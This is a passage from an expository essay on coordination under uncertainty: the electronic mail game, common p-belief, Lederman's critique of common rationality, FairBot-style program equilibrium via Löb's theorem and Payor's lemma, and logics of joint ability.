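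If it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob both maximise their expected payoff, neither of them ever acts. The proof starts with the agent who has the least reason to act.

1. If Ann sees bad conditions, she does not act.
2. Suppose Bob has received nothing. Either conditions are bad, which has probability 0.5, or they are good and Ann's message went astray, which has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. He is therefore 99% sure that conditions are bad, and does not act.
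3. Suppose Ann has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went astray (0.005), or it arrived and Bob's reply went astray (0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00495). She gives the first possibility a probability of 0.005/0.00995, or 50.25%. If it is true, Bob has received nothing and does not act. The plan therefore has at most a 49.75% chance of success, and Ann does not act.
4. Suppose Bob has received one message, and nothing since his reply. By the same calculation, he is 50.25% sure that his reply went astray, in which case Ann has received no reply and does not act. So Bob does not act either.

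The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. An agent's last message is always more likely to have been lost than the reply to it, because a reply is sent only if the message arrives. Even if the network lost only one message in a million, each agent would still think it slightly more likely than not that the other had received nothing new.

The generals in the coordinated attack problem fail because they insist on a guarantee. Ann and Bob never act either, even though they would settle for 75% confidence. In *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, Morris and Shin (1996) therefore call the result about Ann and Bob the much stronger conclusion.

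The argument depends on the stakes. If the loss from failure were only 0.5, the threshold would be 1/3. Ann could then act without a reply, because the chance that Bob has her message is 49.75%, and the argument would stop at step 3.

### Why the replies do harm

Suppose that Ann's computer sends one message in good conditions and Bob's computer does not reply. Ann acts whenever conditions are good, and Bob acts only if he receives the message. Both already expected to gain from this plan when 95% of messages arrived. Now Ann is 99% sure that Bob has the message, so she expects to gain 0.96 by acting, and Bob is still certain to gain 1 once he has it. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the plan is an equilibrium, and in good conditions it succeeds 99% of the time. With these payoffs, the plan remains an equilibrium as long as fewer than one message in four is lost.

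Never acting is also an equilibrium, because an agent who expects the other to stay at home has no reason to act. The single message makes acting reasonable only for agents who expect each other to act.

If Ann and Bob keep their strategies from the original game and ignore the replies, Ann acts in good conditions and Bob acts if he receives any message. In about 2% of good cases Ann sees no reply, and she would then lose 1.01 on average by acting. Staying at home in those cases would raise her expected payoff, calculated before she sees the conditions, by only about 0.01. But Bob can foresee that she would stay at home, so he waits for a second message before acting. Ann then waits for a second reply, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet 1989) distinguishes strategies that agents have almost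 no reason to abandon beforehand from strategies that they still have almost no reason to abandon once they have their messages. Ignoring the replies is a strategy of only the first kind, because Ann expects to lose by acting when she sees no reply.

Morris and Shin point out that this failure requires two features of the game. One is that the agents cannot commit in advance. Processors that run whatever program their designer gives them can ignore missing replies, so they can coordinate with high probability without anything close to common knowledge. The other is that the agents' interests differ. Suppose that each also lost 3 when the other acted alone in good conditions. If Ann gave probability q to Bob's acting, she would get q − 3(1 − q) from acting and −3q from staying at home. Acting would be at least as good whenever q was at least 3/7, so her probability of 49.75% would be enough.

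### Common p-belief

Levels of knowledge do not explain why one message works better than a hundred. After 99 messages, the agents have 99 levels of knowledge that conditions are good (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on), but nobody acts. With a single message, both agents know that conditions are good and both act, although Ann does not know that Bob knows.

Monderer and Samet's concept of common p-belief does explain it. An agent p-believes a statement if, given its information, it assigns the statement a probability of at least p. Write E^p φ for "everyone p-believes φ", where p is now a probability and not a number of levels. Then:

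C^p φ = E^p φ ∧ E^p E^p φ ∧ E^p E^p E^p φ ∧ …

Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent finite definition. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A statement φ is common p-belief exactly when a p-evident event that guarantees E^p φ has occurred.

Kajii and Morris (1997) give a short proof in *Common p-Belief*. Suppose a p-evident event F guarantees E^p φ. Whenever F occurs, everyone p-believes F, so everyone also p-believes E^p φ, and the same argument applies at each higher level. In the other direction, the event that φ is common p-belief is p-evident because each level implies the one below it, so an agent that gives every level a probability of at least p also gives at least p to all of them together.

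In the single-message game, the arrival of the message is a 0.99-evident event. When the message arrives, Bob is certain that it has and Ann is 99% sure, so good conditions are common 0.99-belief. In the electronic mail game, good conditions are never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Both agents p-believe that conditions are good once the first message arrives. But without a reply, Ann assigns a probability below 1/2 to Bob having received it, so the second level of p-belief requires the reply to arrive. Each further level requires another message, and because the exchange always ends, some level always fails.

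The four-world model, in which Bob replies once and the exchange then stops, is also favourable. Suppose it has the same prior and rate of loss. When both messages arrive, Ann is certain that they have, and Bob is 99% sure. Good conditions are then common 0.99-belief, even though "everyone knows" holds at only two levels. Bob can act once he has Ann's message, and Ann can act once she has his reply. This plan succeeds in 98% of good cases instead of 99%, and Bob, rather than Ann, now risks acting alone. Any fixed limit on the number of messages has a similar effect, because whoever sends the last one is not waiting for a reply.

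Common 3/4-belief is exactly the condition Ann and Bob need. In any equilibrium, let S be the event that the plan succeeds. Whenever S occurs, both have chosen to act, so each gives S a probability of at least 3/4. This makes S 3/4-evident. Since the plan succeeds only when conditions are good, good conditions are common 3/4-belief whenever it succeeds.

Conversely, suppose it is sometimes common 3/4-belief that conditions are good, and let each agent act when it is at least 75% sure that this common belief holds. Since Ann sees the conditions, the common belief can hold only when they are good, and when it holds, both agents act. Anyone who acts under this rule is therefore at least 75% sure of success. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, Oyama (2015) sets out the general result that in such threshold games, the situations in which common p-belief holds make up the largest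 equilibrium.

Monderer and Samet's main theorem covers all games with finitely many players and actions. It concerns strict equilibria, in which anyone who departed alone would do worse. If a set of strategies is a strict equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, then for some p below 1 it is still an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief. Departing alone brings a definite loss, so a small enough doubt about the payoffs does not make it worthwhile. Gonczarowski and Moses add that their results about common knowledge between events carry over in the same way when a failed attack brings a finite loss, with common p-belief between the events replacing common knowledge.

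### Where high confidence falls short

Common p-belief is more demanding than iterated p-belief. Morris (1999) compares the two in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. In iterated p-belief, Ann p-believes φ, p-believes that Bob p-believes φ, p-believes that Bob p-believes that she p-believes φ, and so on, and the same is true of Bob. The two patterns are equivalent for knowledge but not for probabilistic belief, because an agent can be confident of each of two statements without being confident that both are true.

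Suppose Bob sees three equally likely possibilities. In the first, Ann is confident of φ but not that Bob is confident of it. In the second, she is confident that Bob is confident of φ, but is not confident of φ herself. In the third, she is confident of both. Bob gives each of her beliefs a probability of 2/3, but only 1/3 to her having both. Morris shows that an event can almost always be iterated p-belief, with p as close to 1 as one likes, without ever being common r-belief for a given r above 1/2. The equilibrium result requires common belief, which is the stronger condition.

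Small errors of measurement can also destroy common p-belief. Suppose Ann and Bob each measure the conditions for themselves with a small error, and all values over a wide range are equally likely. Each acts if their reading is above some cut-off. If Ann's reading is exactly at the cut-off, Bob's is as likely to be below it as above it, so the plan has at most a 50% chance of success. She therefore prefers a higher cut-off than his, and he prefers a higher one than hers, so no cut-off within the range works. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied this kind of game in 1993, and Morris and Shin say it has all the same implications as the exchange of messages. Roman and Columba, the contestants who watch the sailboat, are better off because 50% is far above their threshold of 1/11.

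A threshold below 1/2 makes coordination much less sensitive to how the agents get their information. Suppose they have a common prior, which gives φ a probability of 1 − δ. For p below 1/2, φ is common p-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

If Ann and Bob share each other's losses, their threshold is 3/7. Under any system of messages, good conditions are then common 3/7-belief with probability at least 1 − 4δ, where δ is the probability of bad conditions. If δ is 1%, that probability is at least 96%. There is no such bound for thresholds of 1/2 or more.

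High confidence is also insufficient when agents can choose from a continuous range of actions. In an example from Morris and Shin, two friends plan to meet on a street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They would like to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather, but above all they want to be close to each other. One sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. Each does best by going to the average of the places where the other might be, weighted by probability. Each friend's dry-weather and wet-weather spots are therefore 98% as far apart as the other's. This can be true of both friends only if both distances are zero, so they go to the same spot whatever the weather. They can't make use of the forecast unless it is perfect. If the bar and the restaurant were the only two choices, a 99% forecast would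 be good enough.

### Coordination that may be late

Halpern and Moses weaken common knowledge in a different way, by allowing agents to learn things at different times. Formally, ε-common knowledge is the greatest solution of X = E^ε(φ ∧ X), where E^ε φ means that each member knows φ at some point within an interval of length ε that includes the present. Eventual common knowledge has the same form but sets no limit on how far apart the times may be. Each state supports its own kind of coordination:

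| State of the group | Coordination it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | All act at the same moment | Two divisions attack together |
| ε-common knowledge | All act within a time ε of one another | Two sites update a record within a second of each other |
| Eventual common knowledge | If one acts, all act sooner or later | Every branch of a bank closes a cancelled account |
| Common p-belief | All act when each thinks success likely enough | Ann and Bob act after a single message |

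The time-based states work well for agents that follow instructions, but they do not give self-interested agents a reason to go first. Morris and Shin show this with an example in which messages always arrive, either at once or after one second, with equal probability. Suppose conditions are good and Ann has sent Bob one message saying so. Each gains 1 per second while both are acting, but an agent who acts alone loses 3 per second. They have no common clock, so Ann can only plan to start a set number of seconds after sending the message, and Bob after receiving it.

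Suppose Bob plans to start y seconds after receiving the message. Then y seconds after sending it, Ann thinks it equally likely that he has started and that he will wait another second. Acting during that second is worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1 to her, so she waits until y + 1. If Ann plans to start x seconds after sending the message, Bob reasons in the same way and waits until x seconds after receiving it. Both x = y + 1 and y = x must then hold, which is impossible, so neither ever starts. If they could be relied on to follow orders, Ann could start when she sent the message and Bob when he received it, and they would never start more than a second apart.

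### Does the failure depend on assuming rational players?

Lederman traces the failure in both the electronic mail game and the generals' problem to the assumption that the players have common knowledge of their own rationality. People in experiments often act after a few messages, and he thinks this can be sensible. He imagines a general who has worked out exactly which levels of knowledge are missing but is not troubled by it. The general reasons that any sensible person would attack after three messages, so the other general will surely attack, and he should too.

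Common belief in rationality rules out this reasoning. In this argument, a general is rational if he attacks only when he believes the other will. Suppose both are rational and both attack. Then each believes that both are attacking. If each also believes that both are rational, then each believes that both believe that both are attacking. Each further level of belief about the attack requires one more level of belief about rationality. Lederman proves that if belief in rationality stops at any finite level, the generals can rationally attack without common belief that they will.

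He gives the example of two generals who have never met. Each thinks the other might be a fanatic who attacks regardless of the consequences, and each thinks the other may suspect the same of him. They exchange notes, each saying that he will attack only if he believes the other will. Once each has sent and received one note, both may rationally attack, though they could not if their rationality were common knowledge.

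The same approach works in the electronic mail game. Suppose Ann may be either an eager type, who acts whenever conditions are good, or an ordinary type, who acts only after a reply. After receiving just one message, Bob can act if he thinks it slightly more than 50% likely that Ann is eager. An ordinary Ann who has received a reply can then act too, if she is confident enough that Bob thinks this way. Both can be rational, and in larger versions of Lederman's model they can also be certain of each other's rationality, and certain of that certainty, as long as there is doubt at some higher level.

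Lederman accepts that generals with common belief in their rationality could not coordinate, but he denies that stipulating this belief brings the paradox back. The intuition was that attacking could make sense for people, and people do not have this common belief. He compares assuming it to treating objects as points in physics, which is often useful but gives an engineer no reason to think that bridges have no length.

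This is a good objection to the claim that coordination always requires common knowledge, or even common p-belief. It does not affect the threshold, because every rational agent who acts in Lederman's models is confident enough of success. The eager Ann acts without a reply, so she is not confident enough. The proof that good conditions are common 3/4-belief whenever the plan succeeds assumed that nobody acts without enough confidence.

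Defenders of Rubinstein's result can reply that it holds beyond his particular arrangement of messages. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic timing and to larger groups that meet publicly but never all together. Critics can point to Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson, who found, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that if sending messages or attending to them reduces an agent's payoff, long exchanges either do not happen or go unread.

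*Uncommon Knowledge*, a companion paper by Lederman (2017), uses the sailboat example to argue more broadly that people never have common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports several replies. Daniel Immerman points out that the chain of possible heights breaks if the players know that some heights cannot occur, for instance because someone has stolen all the boats with masts between 100 and 300 cm. He thinks such gaps are common. Gaps would also help agents who measure conditions with small errors, if conditions were always clearly good or clearly bad. Cédric Paternotte argues that what we ordinarily call common knowledge is really a probabilistic common belief, which a few messages can produce, though it becomes more fragile as the group grows. Thomason treats Lederman's objection as a form of scepticism that needs a philosophical answer, and wants more attention paid to how people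 reason their way to shared attitudes.

Doubts about rationality can also make coordination harder. In the single-message game, Ann can accept a risk of up to about 24% that Bob will stay at home despite having the message, because above that her chance of success falls below 3/4. None of these thresholds explains why she should expect Bob to act at all, since never acting is also an equilibrium. Lederman answers that people learn what to expect from how others have behaved in similar situations. Agents who meet for the first time in an unfamiliar situation need some other basis for their confidence.

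## The view that agents can agree by proving that they will

A computer program can have a basis for expecting another program to act, because it can read the other's code before it decides. If Ann and Bob are programs, Ann can try to prove from Bob's code that he will act, instead of estimating how likely he is to do so. But what Bob does may depend on what he can prove about Ann, so each proof seems to need the other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that programs can get out of this circle and cooperate.

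They study the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which is harder than Ann and Bob's original problem. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets more than 2, say 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, whereas in the original problem Ann had reason to act if Bob did.

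### Programs that read each other's code

In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a workshop version of the same work, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give each program the other's code because agents usually have some information about each other beyond the rules of the game, and full access to the code is the limiting case. They admit that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents.

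In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, since an exact copy cooperates too. But Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other even though they use the same idea.

A more flexible program could run its opponent's code to see how it will act. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

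Barasz and colleagues' program FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they could also both defect because neither can prove that the other will cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

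### The provability operator and Löb's theorem

FairBot's proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs, statements and proofs, so arithmetic can express facts about all three. We write ⊢ φ when Peano arithmetic proves φ, and □φ for the arithmetical statement that such a proof exists. The symbol □ is the provability operator, and it obeys three rules that knowledge also obeys under S5:

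- Necessitation: if ⊢ φ, then ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution (axiom K): ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Axiom 4: ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Axiom T is missing, because Peano arithmetic does not prove □φ → φ for every φ. Löb's theorem settles when it does:

If ⊢ □φ → φ, then ⊢ φ.

One can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only when one can also prove φ. This implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Consistency is the statement □(false) → false, so a system that proved it would also prove "false".

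The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential statement. For any φ, arithmetic contains a statement ψ such that ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In effect, ψ is "if this statement is provable, then φ". The proof also assumes that ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. ⊢ □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ by necessitation and distribution.
2. ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 1 by distribution.
3. ⊢ □ψ → □φ, from line 2, since axiom 4 gives □ψ → □□ψ.
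4. ⊢ □ψ → φ, from line 3 and the supposition.
5. ⊢ ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 4.
6. ⊢ □ψ, from line 5 by necessitation.
7. ⊢ φ, from lines 4 and 6.

Let Ann and Bob be two FairBots, perhaps in different programming languages. Let x_a mean that Ann cooperates with Bob, and x_b that Bob cooperates with Ann. Barasz and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. ⊢ (□x_a → x_b) ∧ (□x_b → x_a), from the code of the two programs.
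2. ⊢ (□x_a ∧ □x_b) → (x_a ∧ x_b), from line 1.
3. ⊢ □(x_a ∧ x_b) → (□x_a ∧ □x_b), because anyone who can prove both statements together can prove each.
4. ⊢ □(x_a ∧ x_b) → (x_a ∧ x_b), from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ x_a ∧ x_b, by Löb's theorem.

The outcome depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. FairBots defect in that case. If each program instead cooperated unless it found a proof that the other would defect, the same five lines would show that both defect.

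### What "robust" and "unexploitable" mean

Barasz and colleagues call this cooperation robust because it doesn't require the programs to have identical code. The two FairBots can even use different proof systems, as long as the systems share enough for the argument to work. For example, one may include an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other an axiom that it is inconsistent.

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable if its proof system proves only true statements, so the version with the false axiom lacks this guarantee. Being unexploitable also makes FairBot's cooperation with itself an equilibrium, because no opponent can get 3 by defecting against FairBot, and so none can do better than the 2 it gets by cooperating.

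FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test, but proving this requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove that even a constant defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore runs the second check in Peano arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against the program that always cooperates, and cannot be exploited. Ann and Bob's original plan does not need the second check, because neither gains by staying at home when the other acts.

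FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, which means their choices depend only on what they can prove about how an opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that the choices two modal agents make against each other follow from their modal formulas alone, and they wrote software that computes those choices. Howard and McAfee's programs are not modal agents, because they treat an opponent differently if someone rewrites its code without changing its behaviour.

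### Payor's lemma and groups

Löb's theorem also covers larger groups. Let x mean that everyone cooperates. If each member cooperates on proof that all the others will, then ⊢ □x → x, and x follows. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, takes a shorter route, using a lemma by James Payor:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

Critch reads □x as "the group verifies that it will cooperate". He reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, in the narrow sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. This is not trivial, because a verifier can have bugs and people can misunderstand their own group. The lemma's assumption is then that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines:

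| Line | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ⊢ x → (□x → x) | Tautology | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy |
| 2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1, necessitation and distribution | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates |
| 4. ⊢ □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5. ⊢ □(□x → x) | Line 4 and necessitation | The group is verifiably trustworthy |
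| 6. ⊢ x | Lines 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

Critch applies the lemma to three agents, each with its own proof system that includes Peano arithmetic. Let x_i mean that agent i cooperates, so that x is x_1 ∧ x_2 ∧ x_3. Let □_i φ mean that agent i's system proves φ, and □φ that all three systems prove it. The theorem has three premises:

- ⊢ □_1(□x → x) → x_1
- ⊢ □_2(□x → x) → x_2
- ⊢ □_3(□x → x) → x_3

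Each agent cooperates if its own system proves that the group is trustworthy. The premises together give ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, so by Payor's lemma everyone cooperates. The same argument works for any number of agents.

The premises give conditions under which an agent cooperates, but they allow it to cooperate in other cases too. A program that always cooperates also satisfies its premise, so the theorem alone does not protect agents from exploitation. Suppose instead that the agents share one proof system and cooperate only if they find a proof of □x → x. The argument that this keeps them safe still relies on Löb's theorem. If any agent finds such a proof, then x is provable by Löb's theorem, and everyone cooperates as long as the system proves only truths.

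Under Critch's condition, an agent that proved the group could never verify its cooperation would, oddly, cooperate for that reason, because □x → x is true whenever □x is false. When □ covers proofs of any length, no consistent system can prove that such verification is impossible, because proving any statement unprovable amounts to proving the system's own consistency.

### How the two routes differ

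Payor's proof uses only necessitation and distribution, while Löb's also needs axiom 4 and the self-referential statement ψ. Payor's lemma therefore holds even in K, the weakest normal modal logic, as Kumar points out in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023). The lemma still involves self-reference, but it is now in the agents' own programs, which depend on what the whole group will do. According to *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026), showing that two programs cooperate requires looking two possible worlds deep with Payor's condition and four with Löb's.

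When □ means provability, the two-player program based on Payor's condition is equivalent to the original FairBot, as *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) notes, so the simpler proof does not produce a new kind of agent. Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) helps to explain this. Demski calls □x belief, □x → x reliability, and □(□x → x) trust, meaning the belief that one's belief is reliable. Trust implies belief by Löb's theorem, and line 2 of Payor's proof gives the converse, so in provability logic an agent trusts its belief in x exactly when it believes x.

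This equivalence is implausible for degrees of belief. Ann may be confident that her opinion about the weather is accurate while thinking good weather unlikely. So Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief, and researchers have hoped that Payor's lemma would do better.

Let □_p φ mean that φ has a probability above p. Distribution fails for this operator. If p is 0.9, for example, Ann may be 92% sure that Bob has her message and 92% sure that he either lacks it or will act, but only 84% sure that he will act, which is below p. Line 2 of Payor's proof needs only the weaker rule that if ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ □_p φ → □_p ψ. This rule is plausible, because nobody should think a statement more probable than something that provably follows from it. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski used it to derive a probabilistic version of the lemma. He was unsure whether his full set of axioms was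 consistent, because they allow statements that refer to their own probability.

Kumar tried to remove this doubt by working in a logic of self-referential probability that Paul Christiano and others had shown to be consistent. In Kumar's version of Critch's theorem, each agent has its own confidence threshold. An agent cooperates if it is confident enough that the group would cooperate whenever the group's confidence in cooperation exceeded the highest threshold.

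Demski objected that Kumar's proof treats having probability 1 as equivalent to being provable. In that logic, a sentence stating that its own probability is below 1 must have probability 1, though it is neither true nor provable. The gap is serious because Kumar uses the equivalence to derive both of the rules he needs. Kumar later added a note calling his framing "somewhat confused", though he stands by some of the intuitions. The reference entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

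A sound version might also guarantee less than agents need. One reader of Kumar's post considered members who cooperate only with some probability once their condition holds. If each of three members cooperates with a probability just above 90%, the chance that all three cooperate may be little more than 70%, below Ann's threshold of 75%. As Demski replied, the conclusion then concerns only the probability the agents assign to cooperation, so it is informative only if their estimates are good.

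### Löb's theorem and logics of belief

Löb's theorem holds for any operator that obeys the three rules, if the language contains self-referential statements such as ψ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that knowledge in S5 and belief in KD45 both obey the rules. S5 includes K_i φ → φ for every φ, so Löb's theorem would make every statement provable. KD45 includes axiom D, by which Bob never believes a contradiction. This is equivalent to B_b(false) → false, so Löb's theorem would make "false" provable. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle.

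Ahrenbach concludes that neither logic suits human-like agents, since people can think about self-referential sentences. He adds that the theory of common knowledge already contains such a sentence, in its fixed-point definition. But the equation for common knowledge always has a solution, while the equation for ψ, ψ ↔ (K_i ψ → φ), may have none. For example, in a Kripke structure with a single world, which the agent considers possible and where φ is false, K_i ψ is equivalent to ψ, so the equation reduces to ψ ↔ ¬ψ, which no ψ satisfies. The theorems about common knowledge do not need such a ψ. The obstacle applies to agents that can formulate ψ, such as programs that reason in arithmetic about their own code.

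Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop axiom 4 for belief, so that an agent may believe φ without believing that it does. In his main proposal, an agent believes φ only if it considers it possible that it knows φ. Dropping axiom 4 blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but his logic still faces the knower paradox, because he keeps axiom T and necessitation for knowledge. Let σ be the statement "agent i does not know σ". If i knew σ, then σ would be true by axiom T, so i would not know it. Therefore i does not know σ, which is what σ states. This proves σ, so by necessitation i knows σ, which is a contradiction.

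Ahrenbach's belief operator escapes the paradox because it lacks axiom T. He leaves open whether agents with such beliefs would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Payor's lemma still applies to them, since it needs only the two rules that he keeps. But their beliefs may be false, so one of them could still cooperate alone.

Provability logic avoids these contradictions by dropping both axioms, T and D. A FairBot therefore cannot prove that its own proof system is sound, and anyone who relies on the program has to assume soundness.

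### When time for finding proofs is limited

FairBot, as defined so far, cannot be run as a program, because no algorithm can always determine whether a proof exists. A practical version checks every proof up to some length N and defects if it finds none. It is still unexploitable, since it cooperates only after finding a proof, but it may defect against a willing partner because the proof is longer than N. Barasz and colleagues note that a bounded version of Löb's theorem ensures cooperation between two such programs if N is large enough. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) developed a version of the theorem for agents with limited memory and processing speed, which can also cooperate without checking that their programs are identical.

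The search may still be impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Shorter arguments could therefore matter, and Critch estimates that his takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor proposed other methods and wanted to extend them to agents with a limited number of steps. He later added that these methods may be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

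Demski also objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very sensitive to the strength of the agents' proof systems. An agent may be confident that two systems are both sound, yet its choice between them can determine whether it cooperates with a given partner.

Simulation may be more practical than proof, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). A program that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The small probability prevents an endless regress. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it then copies that cooperation. Oesterheld's program does not generally work with three or more players. The 2025 paper extends it to larger groups, with the strongest results when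 the programs share a source of random numbers.

### Does proof replace common belief?

Two FairBots reach agreement through a finite proof, without working through levels such as what Ann believes that Bob believes. The endless levels still exist, however. Each program's rule for cooperating is a theorem that both can prove. By necessitation, both can also prove that they can prove it, and so on without end. The same is true of the conclusion that both will cooperate. This is the provability counterpart of common belief, and the programs acquire it from a single shared starting point, much as people acquire common belief from a public announcement.

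That starting point requires each program to have the other's exact code and run with it as input, and their proof systems to overlap. If an unreliable messenger carried the code, Ann might prove that Bob will cooperate if he has received her code, but she could not prove that he has received it, so she would defect. When two FairBots have sound proof systems, neither cooperates unless the other does. If they act at the same moment, Moses's theorem therefore applies, and they must have common knowledge that they are acting, which the reliable exchange of code provides. If Bob can't see the weather conditions, he can learn from Ann's program what she does in good conditions, but not whether conditions are good.

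Payor's lemma also does not help if we read □ as "everyone knows" under S5 or "everyone believes" under KD45. Each agent then takes its own beliefs to be true, so □(□x → x) always holds. The lemma's assumption is then just that everyone cooperates, which is what it was supposed to prove.

Proof gives Ann a reason to expect Bob to act, which high thresholds of confidence could not. But someone must first have written both programs to cooperate when they can prove that the other will. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the programmers must now work out what to expect from each other.

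Barasz and colleagues do not think their results apply directly to people, whose ability to read one another only slightly resembles exchanging code. They consider governments and corporations a closer analogy, but still not a straightforward one. A commenter on Demski's 2025 post suggests a more familiar parallel, the assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do too. Signing one is easier than donating unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project is funded. But the signatories must already have the same project in mind, and x must likewise refer to one particular joint plan. Barasz and colleagues leave open how their agents would choose among several plans.

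## Is it enough that a working plan exists?

Agents who are willing to act together can still fail if more than one plan would work. Suppose Ann and Bob now succeed if they both act at dawn or both act at dusk, but not if they choose different times. They have common knowledge that conditions are good, but they can't communicate, and neither sees the other's choice. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to choose either time, she has a 50% chance of success whichever she chooses. She needs 75%, so she declines.

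Logicians disagree about whether Ann and Bob are able to succeed in this case. In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly developed in 2001, they are able to because some combination of their choices succeeds. The same is true in early logics that combined knowledge with strategy. Critics answer that the members of a group must also know which combination the others will follow.

### Ability as the existence of a strategy

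Coalition logic has an operator ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ for each group G:

The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ is true at a state if and only if the members of G have a combination of actions that makes φ true at the next state, whatever everyone else does.

"Both act at dawn" is such a combination, so Ann and Bob can ensure success. Hawke (2017), in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, gives the same example with two generals who have not agreed on a time to attack. He thinks coalition logic gives the right answer for generals who can communicate and commit to a plan, but the wrong one for generals who cannot.

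Alternating-time temporal logic extends the idea to plans with many steps, where a strategy specifies an action for every state. In the early 2000s, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge added knowledge operators to it to reason about agents who don't know everything about the current state. But strategies in the resulting logic, ATEL, can still depend on information the agents lack, as Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007) point out in *Constructive Knowledge*.

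One example is a robber who wants to open a bank's safe. If he types the right code, the safe opens, and if he types a wrong one, the vault door locks him in. According to ATEL, he can open the safe, because there is a strategy in which he types 00000 if the code is 00000, 00001 if it is 00001, and so on. In ATEL, he even knows he can open it. But he can't follow this strategy, because the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

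Most later logics therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in any two states the agent cannot tell apart. Protocols based on local states already meet this condition.

### Knowing that a strategy exists and knowing which one works

Uniformity does not solve the robber's problem. If the code is 23087, the strategy "type 23087, whatever happens" is uniform and opens the safe. The robber knows that some uniform strategy works, but he doesn't know which one.

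Philosophers describe this as the difference between knowledge *de dicto* and knowledge *de re*. The robber knows *de dicto* that he has a winning strategy if some strategy wins in each state he considers possible, even if the strategy differs from state to state. He knows a winning strategy *de re* if the same strategy wins in all of those states, and he needs this second kind of knowledge to get into the safe.

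The ordinary knowledge operator expresses only knowledge *de dicto*, because it checks the states an agent considers possible one at a time, and a different strategy may win in each. Jamroga and Ågotnes solve this by evaluating formulas at whole sets of states:

The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩φ is true at a set of states if and only if the group G has a single uniform joint strategy that ensures φ from every state in the set.

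An agent has constructive knowledge that it can ensure φ if a single strategy ensures φ from every state it considers possible. The name comes from constructive mathematics, in which proving that an object exists requires producing one.

For a group, the set depends on how the members are supposed to identify their strategy:

| Constructive knowledge | States that one joint strategy must cover | What the members can do |
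|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Those that every member considers possible | Find the strategy by pooling their information |
| Individual, for each member | Those that at least one member considers possible | Each check that the strategy works |
| Common | All reachable states | Each check it, know that the others can, and so on without end |

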